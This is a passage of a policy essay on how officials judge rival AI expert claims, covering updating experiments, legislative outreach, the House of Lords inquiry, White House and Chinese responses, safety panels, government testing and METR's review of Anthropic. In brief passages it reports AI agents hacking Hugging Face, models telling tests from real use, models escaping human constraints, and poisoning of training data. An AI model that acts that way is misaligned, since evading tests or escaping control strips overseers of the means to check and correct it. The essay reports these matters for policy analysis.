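The policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did. They were also more certain, although they said they knew less about such programs. All three groups then made two mistakes: they changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

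Bayes' rule gives a standard for the second mistake. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a person should revise an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new evidence. Variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation. Vaguer evidence has a higher variance, which makes k smaller, so the person should change their belief less.

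Suppose an official expects human-level AI in 2045, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and hears an expert forecast 2030. If the expert's standard deviation is 5 years, k is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and the official should move their estimate to 2033. If the expert's standard deviation is 20 years, k is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the official should move it only to 2042. An official who made the same mistake as Vivalt and Coville's participants would move by more similar amounts in the two cases.

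The participants also ended up too confident. Vivalt and Coville estimate that their 95% confidence ranges were 31% narrower than Bayes' rule would justify. They also estimate that the two mistakes together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% too large. The researchers in the sample did not update significantly better than the policymakers, so research training does not guarantee that people will avoid either mistake.

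The bias toward good news is difficult to apply to AI, because people disagree about what the good news is. An official who expects AGI to bring economic growth would welcome a forecast of AGI by 2030, while one who fears losing control of it would not. The neglect of uncertainty should apply to AI more easily, but it may sometimes do less harm there. In the experiment, the confidence intervals were part of the data, whereas the range around an AI forecast is usually the expert's own judgment. An official who gave narrower ranges more weight would therefore rely most on the most confident expert, who may merely be overconfident. Before using an expert's range, an official needs to know how often the expert's earlier ranges contained the actual outcome.

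Vivalt and Coville also tested ways to present results. People responded better to precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval. A single expert's forecast has no sample size, so this approach has no obvious counterpart there. In a warm-up exercise about temperatures, people responded more to new information when they saw both the confidence interval and the range containing the middle half of the values. A briefing on a survey of AI experts could easily include that range.

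Officials seem to want evidence. Vivalt and Coville describe two experiments that Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran with mayors in Brazil. In one, mayors were willing to pay for information about how well policies work. In the other, mayors learned that sending taxpayers reminder letters is effective and received templates, and the researchers tested whether they would adopt the policy. Vivalt and Coville conclude that policymakers value evidence and can change their decisions in response to it. But this evidence was unusually easy to act on, because research had measured the letters' effect and mayors could use the template the next day. A mayor who hears that AGI may arrive by 2032 has no measured effect to rely on and no ready-made response to adopt.

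Vivalt and Coville list other approaches that have had some success in helping officials interpret evidence, including discussing it with others, seeing many studies combined instead of one at a time, and training in statistics. Seeing several experts' forecasts combined would help an official who has heard only one AI expert, provided the combined forecast shows how much the experts disagree.

### An experiment on AI in state legislatures

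In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists now at Purdue University, ran a large field experiment about AI itself. They worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or one about growing competition with China. Others received factual information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank. All the legislators could sign up for a webinar on AI.

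Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators who were emailed a story engaged with the message 30% more than the control group did. Factual emails worked about equally well, and it made no difference whether the emails focused on economic competition or on social and ethical harm.

Schiff and Schiff call the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured clicks, registrations and attendance at the webinar, not whether anyone changed their mind. The journal paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the question more exactly as "gaining the attention of policymakers". Attention matters because an expert can't persuade someone who never opens the email. The finding also means that an expert with one memorable case may get a hearing as easily as one with better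 data. In the AI dispute, someone who thinks AI is unreliable can cite Williams's arrest, and someone who fears it is becoming too capable can cite the Hugging Face hack.

Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond. But legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more than those with less, so the offices with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach.

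These experiments show how officials respond to a single message or a set of study results. None of them presented officials with two experts who contradicted each other, so any conclusion about how officials would choose between Hinton and LeCun has to be drawn by analogy.

### Where officials get their information

Officials can choose between two experts only if they hear from both. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. The groups included companies, academics, campaigners, the federal government and the media. Only 129 offices, about 2% of those invited, responded in late 2021 and early 2022, so the results are only a rough guide.

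Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies than Republicans did. On AI in general, academics came second for Democrats and third for Republicans. But when asked about specific kinds of issues, both parties placed academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition.

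This pattern could lead the parties to different beliefs about AI capability even if neither distrusts science. The majority that doubted scaling in AAAI's survey came largely from universities, while employees of AI companies tend to expect faster progress. A legislator who hears mostly from companies and one who hears mostly from professors might give different accounts of what "the experts" told them, even if both report accurately.

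Jacobson and colleagues also examined who testified on two AI bills in Colorado. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. In 2022, six academics testified on a bill to restrict facial recognition. They were the largest group of witnesses, and all of them supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, and it won more Republican votes than the 2021 bill.

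Jacobson and colleagues take this as a sign that academics can influence both parties. They may be right, but the bills also differed in many other ways. The first was about racial discrimination in insurance, a subject on which the parties already had positions. Companies that used AI products opposed the first bill, while companies that made them opposed the second. More importantly for disputes about AGI, the six academics agreed. If a committee called six professors to discuss scaling, it would probably hear several views, and each member could quote the one they preferred.

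Some legislators have a technical expert in their office. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came to Washington on a science fellowship and advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. Such an adviser can question a company's engineers on technical points that the senator could not follow. A project description from Rutgers (2024) suggests that these insiders may be the most influential people in bringing research to policymakers, because they already have relationships with them, and that state legislators with scientific training serve as trusted sources for their colleagues. This fits Levy's argument that people mostly extend the trust they already have. But when computer scientists disagree, an office with one adviser is likely to adopt that adviser's view, and colleagues who rely on the same office will repeat it.

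### Asking the AI

Officials increasingly consult AI tools as well. The research and consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 people between February 3 and April 20, 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes them as federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds "key opinion formers" to that description, so some respondents may not have been officials.

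In this survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios reports that this puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies and issues (42%), writing and editing documents (40%) and brainstorming (34%). The 27% figure may therefore be too low, since someone who reads an AI summary before every meeting could easily see it as a way to save time, not as an influence.

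| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 69% | 57% |
| Find AI helpful in shaping their perspective | 30% | 23% |
| Do not use AI in their daily work | 5% | 13% |

An official who asks a chatbot whether scaling will lead to AGI is consulting a product of a company with a stake in the answer. This is a problem even if the company has not tried to influence the reply. Thousands of officials use the same few models, and if those models give similar answers, then by Goldman's reasoning the officials' agreement is little more evidence than a single opinion.

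Outsiders may also be able to influence the answers AI models give. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, into a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the archive's English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 to roughly 40,000. The investigators also got one of Meta's models to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. Of the national security specialists in IST's survey, 55% chose a similar danger, AI-generated intelligence products that distort analysis, as a leading threat.

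Officials who use AI every day get some evidence of what it can do without relying on experts, such as when they see a model draft a good memo or invent a citation. This may partly explain why 51% of Penta's respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies, though Penta did not ask for their reasons. But the chatbot an official uses may be weaker than models that laboratories have not yet released, and a well-drafted memo is little evidence of whether AI will be able to run its own research by 2032.

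## How governments acted on conflicting claims

Public records and statements show what officials did after hearing rival experts and what reasons they gave, while surveys record what officials say they believe. These records and statements are weaker evidence that an expert's claims caused a decision, because a politician can decide first and look for a supporting expert afterward.

### The House of Lords hears both sides

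*Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is an unusually full record of politicians weighing conflicting claims from AI experts. The report comes from the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written submissions, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised it. The committee concentrated on the next three years.

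The committee introduced its task with two analogies. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of a motorcar waving a red flag, and it soon looked absurd. Seatbelts existed from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. The analogies show that governments can regulate too early or too late, but not which error is more likely with AI.

The committee heard from two professors on existential risk. Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models, did "not see a strong existential risk" from them. Stuart Russell said that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they still could not make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to give them that ability. Both men thought existing models fell short, so they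 disagreed mainly about the future.

The committee also cited surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. It concluded that an existential disaster was almost certain not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten.

Neither professor's quoted testimony contains a ten-year forecast, so the committee must have made this one itself. Its reasoning is defensible: if human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance of then causing a disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be 5%. But the 2023 Expert Survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, eight years earlier than in this example. The committee might have been less confident about the decade if it had started from that figure.

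The report's summary is also more definite than the chapter it summarizes. The committee described existential risk in the chapter as a remote possibility whose timing was still "a matter of debate and concern" for some experts. It called such concerns "exaggerated" in the summary, so a minister who read only that would not have learned how unsettled the evidence was.

The committee gave its witnesses' jobs and titles but did not explain why it found some of them more convincing. It warned that companies with open models and companies with closed ones were each seeking favorable rules, and it wanted safeguards against regulatory capture at the government's new AI Safety Institute. Yet when it reported that talk of existential risk was a distraction from more immediate dangers, one of the two sources it cited was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose investments in AI it did not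 mention at that point.

The committee partly sided with Blunsom but also adopted Russell's argument that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should be building safe systems in the first place. It asked the institute to find ways of encouraging designs that are safe from the start.

The committee also took seriously the risk of smaller catastrophes, which it defined as those causing more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought these unlikely within three years. But the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told it that there were no agreed warning signs for them, and the committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. Like Marcus, it doubted the most extreme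 danger but still wanted regulation.

In its report on large language models and generative AI, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee mainly advised that the government had moved too far toward "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms. The Conservative government published its reply on May 2, 2024 (UK Government, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*, 2024). Labour won the general election two months later, so a Labour minister, Patrick Vallance, answered for the government when the Lords debated the report on November 21 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

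The change of government makes it hard to trace any later British policy to the committee. It is also unclear how much the witnesses influenced the committee, because an inquiry into the next three years was likely to give less attention to a danger that most people expect to come later, whoever testified.

Some of the evidence soon became outdated. In early 2024 the committee cited research suggesting that no model could yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, though it did not rule out a sudden advance. Twenty-nine months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

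### How one launch became evidence about a trend

David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Two days later, he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said "doomers" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. He observed that the leading models instead had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths.

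Sacks was cautious in places. He acknowledged strong progress and wrote that the situation was "Goldilocks" for now but "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Fortune (2025) placed him between Huang and Amodei. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, was less cautious, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

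Sacks's observations counted against the idea that one company's AI had already begun to improve itself rapidly, but they were hardly evidence about whether this would happen later. Even someone who accepted the *AI 2027* scenario could expect several companies to have similar capabilities in August 2025. Similar scores also only compare the companies with one another, so all of them could have been improving quickly.

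GPT-5's name probably made the launch look more informative than it was. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been large, and many people expected another like it. But OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the public had already seen much of the progress under other names.

Frequent releases make each launch look much less impressive, even when capabilities improve at the same rate. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it doubles about four times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a sixteenfold increase. A company that released nothing in between would show the whole increase in one launch. If it released four models at equal intervals, the last would only double the task length that the previous one could handle.

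OpenAI also had a better, unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad weeks before GPT-5's launch. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger advance. It predicts that policymakers will accept the story that AI is slowing down and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI, even though the task-length trend shows rapid progress.

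It is harder to name a decision that the launch of GPT-5 changed. President Donald Trump had already shown his preference for light regulation by revoking the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. Disappointment over GPT-5 may have made this policy easier to defend.

Sacks later defended his view with other arguments. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November he blamed public dislike of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Neither argument depends on how good GPT-5 was, so although Sacks may have had several sincere reasons all along, his view does not seem to have rested on the launch.

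### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The White House faced a sharper conflict after September 12, 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development. Altman backed the call and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but Huang considered the risks overblown.

In his first response, on September 13, Trump granted that AI needed some regulation, but he gave no details, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he did not want to lose the country's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

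The next day Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". He gave his reasons in a series of posts, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. He also suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had warned about climate change, which he called a hoax as well. The same day he telephoned Huang, who was recording a podcast, and they agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

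Trump was using versions of Goldman's cues. The remark about climate change is an appeal to track records and illustrates Levy's objection that a track record helps only if people agree on what counts as success. Someone who accepts climate science would count an early warning about global warming in a person's favor.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as criticism of their business sense, but by Goldman's test of interests, calling for such regulation is a reason to think them sincere. Trump did not mention Huang's interest in selling chips. Sacks, by then out of government, had raised the possibility of regulatory capture. Strict regulation can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competitors, so at least one of these explanations must be wrong about the rules the companies would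 end up with.

Trump's administration had also been more willing to intervene than his posts suggest. It had issued its own, fuller order on AI in June and temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. He boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump announced an agreement with the heads of the leading AI companies. It includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The agreement is voluntary, and the Lords committee had thought it naïve to rely on such arrangements.

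On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the task force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The article does not list universities. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have.

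By early November, Trump was saying that AI's risks could be managed and that he did not mind guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on November 19 that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The next day, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

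Trump's statements do not clearly show that the experts gradually won him over. On September 13 he accepted some unspecified regulation, the next day he spoke of a "hoax," and eight weeks later he accepted some unspecified guardrails. His final position was far from what he said on September 14 but close to what he had said the day before.

If his view did change, several things could explain it. The company leaders had visited him at the White House. The Associated Press had noted in September that AI was becoming a political liability, and midterm elections followed on November 3. He was also about to meet Xi and may have wanted something the two of them could agree on. Nothing he said in public shows which of these mattered, or whether any expert's argument did.

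Some members of Congress went much further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower bill, which would ban AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

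Sanders has appealed to the experts' credentials, but their authority on the risk does not automatically extend to the remedy. Amodei wants companies to pace their work so that safeguards can keep up. That is a much weaker measure than banning superintelligence, so a legislator could agree with his entire essay and still vote against the bill.

### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). The article says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival.

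This is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about other problems, such as deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of access to AI. 青原 wants to keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. The proposed cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

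It also names no AI researchers. It relies instead on Xi, whose July speech on AI it treats as the basic guide to policy, and on the World Bank for figures on rich countries' share of the industry. Other official media have appealed to scientific credentials. A July report for the state news agency Xinhua, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (张, 2026), mentioned Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize before giving his warning that AI could turn on humanity. The report also cited a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

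The Chinese government seems to have accepted some warnings about AI while rejecting calls for a slowdown. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing had called some warnings "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, but it had also released a safety framework that warns AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times (2026) reported in September, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described.

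Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some people may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, the journal's website, 求是网, republished the part of the essay on the dangers, including the sentence about human survival, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by the warning. Chinese companies have not obviously changed course, however. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

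The essay also suits China's diplomacy. If AI's dangers cross every border, no country can manage them alone, which strengthens the case for the international bodies China supports, including a new AI cooperation organization in Shanghai. The essay criticizes export controls on AI technology as well. Beijing suspected that American calls for a slowdown were meant to hold China back, while Trump said that limits on American AI would please only China. Each government judged the warnings partly by which country would benefit, which does not show whether the warnings are true.

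### Whether officials follow the industry

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Eryk Salvaggio accused policymakers of trusting AI companies over researchers. He wrote that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it", and argued that politicians facing hard problems want the solution the companies claim to offer.

Salvaggio's main evidence about researchers was AAAI's result on scaling, which concerned the method for reaching AGI, not the date. The Expert Survey's forecasts would have supported him better. His evidence about policymakers was even weaker and came mostly from one interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI. The definition of AGI kept shifting during the interview until, Salvaggio wrote, it was loose enough to cover a calculator. The interview shows that one influential former official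 used the term vaguely, but it doesn't connect any decision to a company's forecast.

The accusation combines the claim that officials believe the companies' forecasts with the claim that they adopt the policies the companies want. Officials could do either without the other.

| Case | Did officials accept that AGI was near? | Did they do what companies wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 2024 | No | Partly: more support for business, but also mandatory tests |
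| White House after GPT-5, 2025 | No, Krishnan called it disproved | Yes, for companies that wanted light regulation |
| White House, autumn 2026 | Trump spoke of "super intelligence" but gave no date | Yes for Huang in September, then a voluntary accord with the companies |
| Qiushi, 2026 | The author treated an intelligence explosion as possible | Unclear, since the essay names no company |

The cases give little support to the claim that officials uncritically accept forecasts of imminent AGI. In 2025 the White House denied such a forecast, and in September 2026 Trump rejected the warnings of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim that policy favors the industry has more support, since both American decisions left companies largely free to regulate themselves. But companies disagreed about what they wanted. Amodei asks for limits and Huang asks for speed, so almost any government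 decision will please some company. Critics therefore need to specify which company they think policy favors, and on which question.

Salvaggio wrote in March 2025, and his examples predate these events. His description may fit the Biden White House better than the Trump White House.

### Whether skeptics made officials complacent

Transformer raised nearly the opposite concern about GPT-5, that doubts about AI progress give officials an excuse not to prepare. Krishnan's remark is the clearest example of an official using doubts this way. If he believed that imminent AGI had been disproved, he had little reason to plan for it.

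The skeptics are responsible for only part of that reasoning. Marcus was among GPT-5's sharpest critics, but he wants strict regulation because he might be wrong about AGI. An official who repeats his doubts about the technology but ignores his advice about the law accepts only part of his position. The Lords committee came closer to combining skepticism with regulation. Its summary dismissed existential risk too firmly, but the committee also wanted mandatory tests and an urgent search for warning signs.

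Skepticism about AI's capabilities explains even less of what happened in September 2026. People can be very confident in AI's power and still be complacent about its danger. Trump described AI as possibly bigger than the Industrial Revolution and tried to rename it "super intelligence", while insisting that a strong president could control it. He did not argue that scaling had failed.

A simpler explanation for much of this is political interest, with politicians choosing the expert who agrees with them. Trump opposed regulation before GPT-5, and the Qiushi essay supports positions that China already held. But it is easy to find an interest that fits a decision after the fact. One could attribute Trump's acceptance of guardrails to concern about voters, but if he had kept calling AI risk a hoax, one could have attributed that to concern about the stock market, which slipped as investors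 considered a slower build-out.

The House of Lords case is the hardest to explain this way. Its members do not stand for election, so the committee had no votes to gain by calling existential risk exaggerated, though members may still have party loyalties and business ties. A decision that went against the official's own interests would be a better test, but none of the four cases includes one. An example would be a leader who had promised light regulation but imposed binding limits after a private briefing, before public opinion or a rival government demanded them.

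## Expert panels and government testing as ways to settle claims

An official who does not want to choose between Hinton and LeCun can leave the judging to specialists, whose methods suit different claims. Since 2023, governments have set up panels that summarize AI research and institutes that test AI models directly. Private evaluators also review some of the companies' own claims.

| Method | A claim it can settle | A question it leaves open |
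|---|---|---|
| A panel reviews published research | Models' test scores have risen sharply since 2023 | Who is right when the panel's own members disagree |
| A government institute tests models | Open models trail closed ones by some months at hacking | What a model can do if the institute never receives it |
| An outsider reviews a company's evidence | The evidence does or doesn't support the company's conclusion | Whether readers who saw the withheld parts would agree |
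| Specialists check a mathematical proof | A certain attack on a code exists | How soon somebody will improve the attack |

### Panels that summarize the research

The countries at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a regular survey of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the latest edition's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the text. The report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report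 2026* (2025).

The writers also decide which research to trust. Twenty researchers noted in *Science* in July 2025 that the first edition's writers considered originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, as well as peer review. The report therefore depends heavily on the writers' judgment, and a skeptic may recall that Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The advisers chosen by about thirty governments are only a partial check on that judgment.

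The first edition recorded disagreement mainly by separating harms that AI already causes, such as scams, privacy violations and biased systems, from those for which the evidence is partial, such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Experts' predictions about the second group differed widely. This separation shows where experts disagree, but readers need a survey to find out how many are on each side.

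The 2026 edition finds that AI capabilities have continued to improve. For the future, it offers scenarios and forecasts, as the law firm Trowers points out in a summary for clients. In those scenarios, progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. Marcus and Kokotajlo could both accept that range. It fairly describes what the experts know, but a minister who commissioned the report to find out which of the two to believe would not get an answer from it.

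The UN General Assembly established its own panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February for three years, as Minkara explains on the website of the UN's Washington information center. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but readers can't tell who objected to what, because the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

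The panel is fairly definite that recent progress has been rapid and in some areas accelerating. Like Williams, it points to the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Such figures soon go out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

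Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the two panels draw on much the same research. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement therefore gives an official weaker evidence than agreement between two independent panels would. A panel is also unlikely to produce a consensus simply by meeting, since months of adversarial collaboration hardly changed the two sides' estimates of the danger.

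### What government testers can see

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs its own tests on models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. It has also studied how AI persuades people, and compared open models, whose inner workings anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. In one comparison, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On hacking, at least, officials can use this result to correct both experts who say open models are far behind and experts who say they have caught up.

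Governments have good reasons to run such tests themselves. The United Nations panel points out that companies design most of the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, as Marcus suspected had happened with the questions he put to GPT-3. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on data reserved for testing.

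The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. A tester may therefore miss a dangerous ability even when the questions are secret. One possible remedy is to examine the activity inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but for a closed model, that requires much deeper access than a customer has.

The British institute has no legal power to demand access to companies' models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly would not let it test their new models. This was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That same month, Amodei was proposing to give independent evaluators desks and badges. A company that chooses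 its evaluators can accept one and refuse another, so a promise of access is worth more when it names the evaluators who will get it.

The AI Security Institute does not seem to want more power over the companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff write that they are not trying to impose requirements but hope to help the industry develop good practice.

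Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department and assesses the safety of new AI models. But it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, as reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unpublished tests may still inform the president, but state legislators and voters have to take the White House's word for the results, just as they would take a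 company's.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Some companies show outsiders evidence that they don't make public. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR examined that conclusion in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

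METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An official who heard only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would miss the most important point, that this agreement rests mainly on the models' limited ability and so gives less reassurance as they improve.

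Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learned this only because METR could say which way the hidden examples had moved its opinion, and they still can't check whether METR interpreted those examples correctly. In November, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers with the novice's problem of deciding how far to trust METR.

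### What should count as evidence

The *Science* article of July 2025 was mainly about how governments should use evidence on AI. Its twenty authors include Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher. They want evidence that officials can both trust and act on. Standards for credible evidence vary by field. Health officials usually look for randomized trials, while economic officials also accept forecasts from theoretical models, but AI policy has no settled standard.

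To make evidence easier to act on, the article recommends focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Suppose that 5 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 6 in 100 could do it with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk would be one percentage point, and a government might reduce the danger more by controlling the sale of laboratory materials than by restricting the chatbot. The idea is less useful for loss of control. Existing tools pose almost none of that risk, so nearly all of it is marginal, and comparing AI with those tools doesn't help anyone estimate it.

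*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief for policymakers, deals with the narrower problem of how to tell whether a test result supports the claim a company bases on it. It recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A test can directly measure accuracy in arithmetic, for example, but it can measure abstract qualities such as intelligence only indirectly, so claims about those qualities need much more evidence.

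One example from Salaudeen and colleagues is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students in which several AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. This result is strong evidence that these systems can solve olympiad problems, especially since the organizers write new ones each year. A company might go further and claim that its system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Checking this broader claim against the five kinds of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues list gives roughly these answers.

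| Question | Answer for an olympiad gold medal |
|---|---|
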